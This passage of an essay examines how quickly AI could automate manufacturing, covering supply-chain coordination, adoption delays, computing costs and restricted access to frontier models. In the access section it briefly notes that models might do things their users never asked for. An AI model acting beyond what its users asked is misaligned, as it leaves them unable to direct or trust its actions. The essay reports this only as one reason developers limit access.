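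Members also can't see far along the supply chain. Under Catena-X's One-Up/One-Down principle, a company deals with its direct suppliers and customers. In October 2026 the network was still recruiting people to work out how a company might legitimately see further without exposing business secrets, as Catena-X's *New Working Group "N-Tier Data & Supply Chain Network Transparency"* (2026) explains. An AI planning a whole supply chain would need that longer view from the start. Links between industries are at an even earlier stage. EIN Presswire's *Catena-X meets Factory-X* (2026) describes an exchange that two companies built as a trade fair showcase, connecting the car network with a similar project for factory equipment.

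Chinese firms may find it easier to automate together. Beecham (2026), in *China Speed*, links Chinese carmakers' lead to faster and more integrated collaboration with suppliers. He interviewed Catena-X, which may have an interest in stressing this gap because it offers a remedy for it, but MHP also puts China ahead in supply-chain transparency. If these sources are right, European experience is a poor guide to how long firms elsewhere would take.

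### When the AI supplier is a rival

A manufacturer that lets AI run its plants depends on its AI supplier, and the two may become competitors. This happened in 2026 to Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several developers, including OpenAI. In April SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August.

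Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor, as the contract allowed within a limited time after a change of owner. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access to its existing models on 12 November and refused to supply new ones. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* recounts that he had conceded that xAI trained its own models on the output of OpenAI's. So the supplier also had something to fear, because a customer that owns an AI laboratory can use the models it buys to train its own.

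On 12 November, the planned cutoff date, OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that the tool now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, which OpenAI had been about to release when it gave notice. The deal includes stronger protections around the use of the models and their output, but neither company has disclosed the financial terms or said what the protections are. Clubic relays TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses about OpenAI's motives, such as wanting more revenue before it sells shares to the public.

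Cursor was in a strong position throughout. Its chief executive said OpenAI accounted for 5% of its customers, and Anthropic promised more computing power for its models in Cursor. Customers could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts, although Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists features that would not have worked that way, including autocomplete and background agents. Cursor had also built its own model on a Chinese developer's open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are published. However, UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor told US congressional committees it would look into giving up Chinese models.

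The outcome is some evidence that bitter rivals will keep trading when both gain from it, but it is less reassuring for a factory. A programmer can pick another model from a menu, whereas the program at Yokkaichi first went through six months of trials. OpenAI gave eleven weeks' notice. A plant that needed similar trials for a replacement would have to return to manual control until they were finished, and it might no longer employ anyone who knew how. Manufacturers can guard against this with longer notice periods, a second supplier or a copy of the model on their own computers, but each adds to the cost of handing over control.

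### Ways round, and how long they take

Firms already coordinate through prices, without sharing a planner or revealing their secrets. When gearboxes run short, their price rises, gearbox makers expand, and robot designers look for ways to use fewer. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that prices could coordinate people better than any central authority, because they draw on knowledge that no planner could collect. Denain and Rivière's estimate for humanoid robots doesn't depend on a common plan either, though it assumes unlimited money.

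Firms learn less from prices about what other firms are about to build. Suppose that makers of robots, gearboxes, machine tools and castings each need a year to expand, and that each starts only when its customer in the chain places larger orders. Expanding the whole chain then takes four years, though the four firms could do it in one if they shared a plan. Forecasts and long-term purchase contracts remove part of this delay. They would have to work much better than they do now in an economy that doubled every year, because a forecast that was off by a year would lead firms to build half or twice the capacity needed.

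One owner could remove the conflicts over secrets and hold-up by taking over the whole chain. Building each stage is slow. Henry Ford's River Rouge complex, which made its own steel and glass, took about a decade to complete. Tesla announced its own battery cell in 2020 and broke ground on a lithium refinery in Texas in 2023, and it still buys cells from other companies. Buying existing firms is quicker. SpaceX went from holding an option on Cursor to owning it in about four months, but the purchase also allowed OpenAI to cancel the contract, so a company that buys one link of a chain can lose another. Competition authorities would also scrutinize a merger of industrial rivals. A single owner would still have all the difficulties that large firms have in changing their own plants.

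A new company can avoid old equipment and data formats by designing everything for AI from the start. Xiaomi announced in March 2021 that it would make electric cars and delivered the first ones about three years later, which is quick for the industry. But Xiaomi was already a rich manufacturer, and it bought major parts, including batteries, from existing suppliers. An entrant would need longer if it wanted to control every stage of production itself. Otherwise, it would have to negotiate with the same firms as everyone else.

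Governments can also tell firms what to do. In January 1942 President Roosevelt created the War Production Board, which within weeks stopped the manufacture of cars for civilians. Getting factories to work to a common plan took longer. The board at first ranked orders by priority, but the armed forces gave so many contracts a high priority that the ranking became much less useful. That November the board announced a better system, the Controlled Materials Plan, which took full effect in the summer of 1943. So even in wartime, with the power to compel firms and to exempt them from competition law, the United States needed about a year and a half to coordinate its factories.

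The board managed this without seeing inside every plant. It allocated only steel, copper and aluminium, reasoning that a firm without metal could not build the wrong thing, and left private managers to run their factories. This suggests that a planner seeking fast automation might need to control only a few scarce inputs, perhaps gearboxes, chips and electricity, rather than all 71 industries in Binder's model. A government would still need a reason to take such powers in peacetime, most likely fear that another country is automating faster.

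## Why do firms take years to adopt machines that already work?

A company that needs nobody else's cooperation may still put off automating for years, because its older machines still run and a new one has to earn more than it costs. The company often also has to rebuild the factory to get the full benefit. The usual example is the electric motor, which took almost four decades to overtake the steam engine in American industry.

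### How factories went electric

In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop work in a whole room.

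Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Early buyers usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but its weaving floor worked as before. Around 1900, steam engines still supplied about 80% of factories' mechanical power by Devine's figures, and electric motors supplied less than 5%, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

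In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used the history of factory electrification to explain why computers had by then done little for productivity. He argued that electricity brought large gains only after manufacturers redesigned their plants around it. They first gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, and later gave every machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, they could build light, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without shutting down the rest.

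The gains were large once such plants became common. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that US manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

David and Wright attribute the long wait largely to steam-driven factories that still worked and did not pay to replace, however good the new design was. Then electricity became much cheaper, and the end of mass immigration from Europe left industrial wages 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* suggests that owners may also have struggled to work out what a fully electric factory would look like. A capable AI could work that out for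 them, but their old plants would still be serviceable.

Nobody can say exactly how much of the boom electricity produced, because higher wages, Ford's assembly line and a favourable climate for investment also contributed. But steam spread slowly too. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in an IMF article (2025), found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

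### A loss before the gain

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a "productivity J-curve", in which a major new technology appears to lower productivity before raising it. Suppose ten workers make 100 parts a day. Their employer assigns two of them to redesign the line for a year, and output falls to 80. Official statistics show a 20% drop in productivity because they don't count the new design as output. When the new line opens, the same ten workers make 130 parts, and the statistics overstate the improvement because part of it is a return on the earlier design work. In the United States, steam took nearly 50 years to show up in productivity statistics, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*

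In that example, the drop comes largely from bookkeeping, but *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) also found real disruption. McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau on a 2021 survey of factories, which predated ChatGPT and covered technologies such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. To compare plants, they combined the survey answers into an index of how much each plant used AI. They also compared about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017 and tracked later growth up to 2021.

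Plants one standard deviation higher on this index were 1.33% less productive than otherwise similar plants. (A standard deviation measures how far plants typically lie from the average.) Among the firms compared over time, the loss was about 2%. Another method gives a loss of 44%, but it measures the effect on plants that took up AI only because they had people who understood it, about 3% of the sample. These plants tended to have less digital data than average, so the 44% is a warning to ill-prepared adopters rather than an estimate for manufacturing as a whole. An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claims "causal evidence" in its abstract, but in the 2025 draft McElheran and colleagues say that they did not design the method behind the 44% to give definitive causal estimates.

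They also found that AI use led plants to hold more half-finished goods, install more robots and cut staff, as one would expect during a difficult reorganisation. The pandemic made 2021 an unusual year for factories, but the firms compared between 2012 and 2017 also lost productivity.

Many firms recovered. Those that used AI by 2017 and were still in business in 2021 had grown faster than other firms. Using one standard deviation more AI was associated with 0.8% employment growth over four years in which total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, it was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker. These results exclude firms that closed, possibly including some ruined by AI projects. The data also don't record when each firm adopted AI, so they can't show how many years the loss usually lasts.

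Plants at least 25 years old lost the most. They dropped practices that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff and making sure workers knew the production targets. Young firms have fewer such practices to drop. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping these practices accounts for roughly half of the older plants' losses.

### From six weeks to four years

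Binder's estimate that a robot could pay for itself in six weeks counts only the price of the robot. A factory owner also has to buy grippers, fixtures, guards and conveyors, and pay engineers to program and test the whole installation. Manufacturers call this integration, and by a common rule of thumb it costs several times as much as a robot arm. The table starts from Binder's figures and adds illustrative figures for other costs one at a time.

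| What the calculation includes | Outlay | Saving per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone, replacing $30-an-hour labour every hour of the year | $30,000 | $262,800 | 6 weeks |
| One shift, or 2,000 hours a year | $30,000 | $60,000 | 6 months |
| Integration at three times the robot's price | $120,000 | $60,000 | 2 years |
| $20,000 of output lost during installation | $140,000 | $60,000 | 2 years 4 months |
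| $15,000 a year for maintenance and supervision | $140,000 | $45,000 | 3 years 1 month |
| Cost of capital at 12% a year | $140,000 | $45,000 | 4 years 1 month |

Working hours matter about as much as integration. The same robot would repay the $140,000 in about eight months if it ran around the clock, even with maintenance and supervision costing three times as much. But many factories run only one or two shifts, and automating one job doesn't give them enough orders to run all night.

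Wages matter even more. Where labour costs $10 an hour, a robot on one shift saves $20,000 a year, or $5,000 after maintenance and supervision, which is less than the $16,800 of interest. AGI could make manual labour cheaper for a while if office workers who lost their jobs looked for factory work. But Binder expects that at first investors will compete for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods will rise, and more people will go to work in factories. If that pushed up wages, robots would pay for themselves sooner.

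Uncertain demand makes a payback time of several years risky. If a customer drops the product after three years, the firm has saved $135,000, which is less than it spent, even before interest. It still owns a second-hand robot, but the fixtures may not fit any other product.

Rapid progress can be a reason to wait. Suppose the cost of the whole installation falls by 20% a year. By waiting a year, the firm saves $28,000 on the purchase and $16,800 in interest but gives up $45,000 in labour savings, so it loses only $200. If the cost fell slightly faster, the firm would do better to wait, and it might face the same choice the following year. Competition can change this calculation, because a firm that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

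Firms also delay because they already own equipment that works. Suppose an existing line makes a part for $8 in labour, materials and energy. A new automated line would cut those costs to $5 but add $4 per part to cover its purchase, for a total of $9. A company starting from nothing would choose the automated line, because a new line of the old type would also add $4 per part, for a total of $12. A company that already owns the old line should keep using it at $8 per part, because it can't recover the money it spent on that line. Owners of steam-driven factories faced a similar choice.

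If firms replaced things only as they wore out, at the rates in Binder's growth calculation, they would take roughly five to ten years to replace equipment and 25 to 50 years to replace buildings. They would replace a production line sooner if a new one could make a part for, say, $7, including the cost of the line itself, while the old one cost $8 per part just to run.

### How many firms use AI now

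About 22% of American firms were using AI in July 2026, according to the Census Bureau. The data on factories are older. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of US plants used any AI in 2021. The two figures are close only by coincidence, because the factory survey defined AI use differently, asking about many specific uses, from quality control to sales forecasting. A narrower definition lowers the share of plants to 13%. Adjusting the broader figure for how heavily each plant relied on AI lowers it to about 8%.

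Nearly 65% of these plants already used statistical forecasting software. Cost was the most common obstacle to industrial AI in 2021, as it had been to the electric motor. When plant managers were asked in the survey what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, 43% named cost, 28% said it was hard to find a use for it, 12% named a lack of expertise and 9% named the attitudes of employees. Only about 1% named uncertainty about regulations or industry standards, although that might matter more to a manager who wanted to leave a plant unattended.

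### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread much as electricity did. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they predict that AI's transformative effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades". The effects could still be large, since electricity is also a normal technology in their sense and it changed nearly every industry.

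In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the development of AI models from the creation of useful products, early adoption and the later adaptation of people and organisations. A laboratory can speed up model development, but it has much less influence over how quickly a manufacturer rearranges a plant, retrains its staff or comes to trust a new supplier. People can try a tool quickly and still take years to reorganise their work around it. The slides report that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

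This argument is especially strong for factories. To learn how a controller performs in winter, engineers must run it through a winter or build a very good simulator, which itself needs data from the plant. Small error rates also add up. If a product needs 20 operations and a robot performs each correctly 99% of the time, only 82% of the products come out right. Raising the success rate to 99.9% brings that to 98%, but proving that a machine is that reliable takes thousands of trials. Narayanan and Kapoor have studied this gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably, and in February 2026 they published a paper with Stephan Rabanser that tries to measure it.

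Narayanan and Kapoor have since extended the argument. In a May 2025 essay, listed in their *At a glance*, they argued that AGI is not a milestone because no level of capability will lead to sudden effects. In June 2026 they argued that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. Software is a hard case for them because programmers have adopted AI unusually quickly, and Binder points out that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But engineers could stop writing code without being replaced if they now spend their time deciding what to build and checking the results.

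Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity. The main candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. He added that he was not very worried about it.

### Binder's reply: new workers, not new machines

Binder argues that the time adoption takes would postpone an industrial explosion, not stop it. He argues that AGI would also spread faster than earlier technologies, because it would be more like skilled labourers joining the economy than like cars or trains. A car is of little use without roads and fuel stations, but a skilled worker can start in an old factory by reading the manuals, asking questions and using the tools already there. Binder also notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer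 or the internet did.

AGI could shorten the kind of delay seen in electrification because, unlike an electric motor, it could by definition do the remote part of redesigning the factory. It could plan the new layout, program the robots and connect the old software. In the payback example, if AI reduced integration from $90,000 to $30,000, the outlay would fall to $80,000 and the payback time, before interest, would fall from just over three years to less than two. Guards and fixtures would still cost money, and the line would still have to stop while someone installed them.

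The comparison with skilled workers is strongest for office work, because in a factory someone also has to buy a robot for the AI to control. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that better AI would reduce the number of prototypes that robot designers need but not eliminate them, since simulation is a poor substitute for seeing how a touch sensor holds up to a month of intense use. A reader objected that people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so a very capable AI should learn at least as quickly. This objection is convincing for existing robots but doesn't address jobs that need better ones.

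Binder's argument is strongest for new factories. He expects an automated factory to cost little more than an ordinary one, because its designers can plan for robots from the start. If machines supplied the labour, companies could add automated plants without waiting for the old ones to wear out. After three doublings of capacity, the original factories would make up only an eighth of the total capacity, so their owners' reluctance to change would matter little. The better results of younger American plants are consistent with this argument, although those plants used much simpler AI and still employed human workers.

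But firms may have to adapt more than once. Manufacturers reorganised their plants around groups of electric motors, then again around individual motors. If each generation of robots also required a new layout, Binder's argument would hold only if AI made each reorganisation cheaper than the last.

Current adoption figures can't settle the dispute. Binder says that today's systems are not close to AGI and that he has failed to automate his own job, so slow adoption in 2026 doesn't contradict him. Rapid adoption after a breakthrough in self-improving AI wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they make an exception for such a breakthrough.

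Sending the same general-purpose AI to a series of unfamiliar plants would provide better evidence. If the tenth plant still took seventeen months, as Yokkaichi did, or integration still cost several times as much as the robots, Narayanan and Kapoor's view would look right even for very capable AI. Binder's view would look right if preparation took only weeks and companies with new automated plants began taking customers from companies that kept their old plants.

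## Is there enough computing power to run industry?

To replace a factory worker, a robot needs software that can make the worker's decisions, and that software runs on chips that other buyers also want. Even with capable AI and plenty of robots, factories might have to wait for enough computing power to run millions of copies of the AI at once.

### What limits the number of copies

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with stored data about everything the model has read so far on that task. One fetch of the parameters can serve hundreds of tasks, but each task has its own stored data, so a chip can handle fewer tasks when the model has to keep track of more in each one.

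Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The calculation assumes racks of 72 chips and 35 tokens a second for each task, about the slowest speed that users find acceptable. The results imply that one rack could run roughly 12,000 copies of the model if each worked from 8,000 tokens of text, but only about 300 if each worked from 128,000. An AI running a plant would have to consider drawings, alarm records and sensor readings, so the lower number is probably more realistic.

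While a model generates text, its chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Fast memory is therefore as important as fast processors. It makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Chips, memory and electricity in 2026

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform about 2 quadrillion simple operations a second, or 2 PFLOP/s. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that new chips take months to install, so probably between 12 and 16 million were running.

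Quarterly sales of new computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the total sold grew at that rate throughout 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of December.

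Running the equivalent of 15 million H100 chips takes over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to a January estimate by Epoch AI reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Developers have kept finding larger power supplies, and the record supply for a single data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Local opposition could make the next sites harder to get.

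Memory may be harder to expand. Kwak Noh-jung runs SK Hynix, a South Korean company and Nvidia's largest memory supplier. In July he predicted that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history and that demand would exceed his company's capacity even beyond 2030 (Yang and Li, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*, 2026). In August he said the company expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030, according to a Korean news report relayed by Borecraft (*SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of 2030*, 2026). Chey Tae-won, the chairman of the parent group, blames a lack of capacity to process wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. Digital Watch's *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that securing more wafers takes at least four to five years and that supply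 will fall over 20% short through 2030.

Both men sell memory, and customers who expect a long shortage will pay more and sign longer contracts. Kwak also gave his July interview on the day SK Hynix's shares began trading on Nasdaq. The industry has a history of building too much after a boom, and SK Hynix made an operating loss as recently as 2023. The bank UBS forecasts a shortage until at least the second quarter of 2028.

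Supply can keep growing during a shortage, which means only that customers want more than they can get at the current price. But the South Korean government plans to double the country's memory capacity within five years, or about 15% a year, while new AI computing capacity has been growing 2.5-fold. Newer memory chips help by storing more data per wafer. AI companies will probably also have to outbid phone and computer makers for some of the memory they need.

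### A fleet for American manufacturing

Binder's figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* allow a rough estimate of how much computing power factories would need. He assumes that software running at 1 PFLOP/s could match a person, based on the central estimate of the brain's computing power in a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith. People work about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one worker takes 0.23 PFLOP/s, averaged over the year. A server with eight current chips delivers about 30 PFLOP/s and could replace about 130 workers.

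US manufacturing employed about 12.7 million people in 2025. Replacing them all would take about 98,000 servers containing 780,000 chips, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At Binder's price of $425,000 per server, including its share of the data centre, the fleet would cost about $42 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

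Carlsmith's plausible range runs from a hundredth of the central estimate to a hundred times that estimate. The table shows the same calculation across that range, with one intermediate case added.

| Computing to match one person at work | H100-equivalents needed | Compared with all sold by end of 2025 | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 PFLOP/s | 15,000 | 0.07% | $420 million | 12 megawatts |
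| 1 PFLOP/s (central) | 1.5 million | 7% | $42 billion | 1.2 gigawatts |
| 10 PFLOP/s | 15 million | 73% | $420 billion | 12 gigawatts |
| 100 PFLOP/s | 150 million | 7 times as many | $4.2 trillion | 120 gigawatts |

At the central estimate, computing power would hardly limit manufacturing, but at the upper end, American factories would need several times as many chips as the world had bought by the end of 2025, and about a quarter as much electricity as the United States now uses.

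Even the central row is somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that chips always run at their rated speed. When Epoch AI compared its theoretical model with real tests, the model fit best when it assumed that chips reached 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Correcting for that would raise the requirement from 1.5 million H100-equivalents to between 2.3 and 5 million. The calculation also spreads the work evenly over day and night. If every factory ran the same day shift, they would need more than four times as many chips during the day, and those chips would sit idle at night unless someone else rented them.

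A bigger problem is that Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match a human brain, and the first AGI may use a different amount. Engineers might find a more efficient method than evolution did, or they might build AGI with a much less efficient one.

But even a hundredfold error might only postpone automation. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would grow a hundredfold in just under five years. Even if the economy doubled every year, and its factories' need for computing doubled with it, the stock of chips would grow faster. That growth may not last, however. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026 and notes that it already takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. They can't keep raising this spending by 70% a year for long unless AI greatly increases what the economy produces. If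 the stock of chips grew by only 50% a year, a hundredfold increase would take more than eleven years.

### A second estimate, from token prices

The price of running today's models provides another estimate of the cost, one that requires no assumption about the brain. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI. Epoch AI calculates that, at May 2026 prices, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. These figures include the cost of reading 25 input tokens for each output token, most of them at the discount that suppliers give for text the model has already processed.

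A model that wrote 35 tokens a second without a break would produce 126,000 an hour. That would cost about $7.60 with Claude Opus 4.7 or $1.50 with Kimi K2.6, compared with $30 for an hour of labour. Running enough copies to cover all 12.7 million manufacturing jobs would cost about $190 billion a year with Opus or $38 billion with Kimi.

Together, the copies would write about 100 million tokens a second, averaged over the year. If each worked from a long text of 128,000 tokens, running them on Kimi K2.6 would need a fifth of the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the copies would use 8% of the total. This is close to the 7% in the table, but partly by luck, because the share would fall to 0.2% with short texts of 8,000 tokens and rise to 40% with long texts and a model that needed five times as much computing.

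Neither model could do a factory worker's job today. A model that could do it might need many more tokens, because it would have to process camera images continuously and might reason at length before acting. With ten times as many tokens, an hour of Claude Opus 4.7 would cost $76, much more than an hour of a person's work.

### Factories against other buyers

A company that uses a chip to run a factory gives up what the chip could have earned elsewhere, which economists call the opportunity cost. At the central estimate, one H100-equivalent can do the thinking of two workers at a time and so replace $60 of labour an hour. Part of that $60 has to pay for the robots, and the rest is the most a factory could pay for an hour of the chip's time.

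By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That comes to less than $6 an hour for each H100-equivalent, so factories could easily outbid Anthropic if the central estimate were right. If AI needed ten times as much computing, a chip would replace only $6 of labour an hour, leaving almost nothing to pay for robots after the chip's rent. At the upper end of Carlsmith's range, it would replace only 60 cents of labour an hour. That is less than the rent, so manufacturers would keep their workers however many chips were for sale.

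Other buyers would also outbid manufacturers once AGI existed. If the same chip could do the work of two programmers who each cost $100 an hour, it would earn $200 an hour in an office and $60 in a factory, so manufacturers would have to wait until the better-paid work ran short. That might not take long, because at the central estimate the chips sold by the end of 2025 could do about 170 million jobs, more than the number of workers in the United States.

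AI research could absorb far more computing, because the amount of research to do isn't fixed. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training. Its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. That pace can't last, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year, but it shows how quickly a laboratory can find uses for more chips. A laboratory that fears losing its lead may keep chips for research even when factories would pay more for them.

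Much of this competition also takes place inside companies rather than on the open market. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. These companies can reserve chips for their own projects regardless of what a steelmaker would pay for them.

There were signs in 2026 that computing power was scarce. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, and Anthropic reduced customers' usage limits at peak times. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, an unsigned article, adds that OpenAI's finance chief said the company was passing up opportunities for lack of computing power, and that OpenAI had scrapped its video-generation model. If scarcity was the reason, a consumer service lost its chips to a more valuable use, and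 a factory could lose its chips in the same way.

Epoch AI also found that two rough measures of demand, the tokens processed by Google and by all providers together, had been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. The measures are imperfect, partly because nobody knows how many of those tokens came from small, cheap models. Not every company is short of chips. According to Yang and Li, chipmakers' share prices fell partly because of reports in the summer that Meta wanted to sell spare computing capacity.

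### Cheaper models, smaller models and rare exceptions

Chips became more expensive to rent in 2026, but the price of completing a given task has fallen steeply in recent years. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on various tests has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Developers make models smaller and more efficient, and newer chips run them faster. If efficiency improves tenfold while chip rents rise by 30%, the task still becomes 87% cheaper.

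A factory owner could wait for the price of a capable model to fall. If the first model able to run a plant cost $76 an hour and prices fell ninefold in a year, an equally capable model would then cost about $8.40 an hour. Prices may fall more slowly than test scores suggest, because a small model can match a large one on familiar questions and still fail when a machine does something unusual. Even so, a high initial price would probably delay adoption by a year or two rather than prevent it.

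Robots can also carry their own computers. In 2025 the American robot maker Figure announced Helix, a system that runs entirely on chips inside the robot. A model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene several times a second, and a much smaller one adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. A fast model on the robot is useful even where computing is plentiful, because a trillion-parameter model in a distant data centre would respond too slowly to catch a slipping part. Small models are also improving quickly. In 2025 the best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Small models still need memory, so robots that carry them would compete with data centres for some of the same scarce wafers.

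A factory may not need a language model for routine work. A capable AI could write and test many small, single-task programs like the one at Yokkaichi, then leave them running on cheap industrial computers. The factory would need the AI again only when one of these programs could not handle a situation.

This could save a great deal of computing. If AI needed 100 PFLOP/s to match a person, replacing every American manufacturing worker would take 150 million H100-equivalents. If small programs handled 98% of the working time and called on the large model for the other 2%, data centres would need only 3 million. But plants would need access to the large model immediately, and a heatwave or a dip in the power supply could disrupt hundreds of them in the same hour. Their owners would have to pay for capacity that stood idle most of the year, share it with customers who could give it up at short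 notice, or shut some plants down until the large model was available.

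## Who gets to use the most capable systems?

A manufacturer that can afford the computing power may still not be allowed to use the best AI. Developers usually keep their most capable models on their own servers and sell access to them, so every request passes through the developer's systems. The developer can turn a customer away, block certain requests, send requests to a weaker model or switch the service off for everyone. Governments can also order developers to do so.

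Developers and governments restrict access to the most capable models because criminals might use them to break into computers or make biological weapons, and because the models might do things their users never asked for. A government might also want to keep a powerful technology from foreigners, and a developer might earn more by using its best model than by selling it. Most of these reasons have little to do with manufacturing. In 2026, the effect on manufacturers depended mainly on whether a restriction covered a whole model or only its dangerous uses.

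### From about fifty organisations to everyone

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not offer it to the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to Project Glasswing, a consortium whose members would use it to find and repair such flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the members included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic later added about 150 more, in over 15 countries.

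Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a consortium because it was worried about hacking, so a steelmaker outside the consortium couldn't use the model even to design a conveyor. It could still buy access to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months old but clearly less capable.

This complete restriction lasted less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to selected partners, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check customers' requests to Fable and its answers, and intervene when they detect something that could help with hacking or biological weapons.

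Fable 5 ended the restriction for most manufacturers, but some could still run into the safeguards, such as a company that grows microbes to make enzymes or an engineer who tests a plant's control system for security flaws. Anthropic also reduced Fable 5's performance when customers used it to build their own AI software or hardware, and at first did not tell them, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. After complaints, Anthropic promised to notify customers when they were getting a weaker model. This limit might affect a designer of AI chips, though a car-parts maker would hardly notice it.

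### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government banned all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban was an export control, a legal limit on supplying technology to foreigners, and it took effect immediately. It also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

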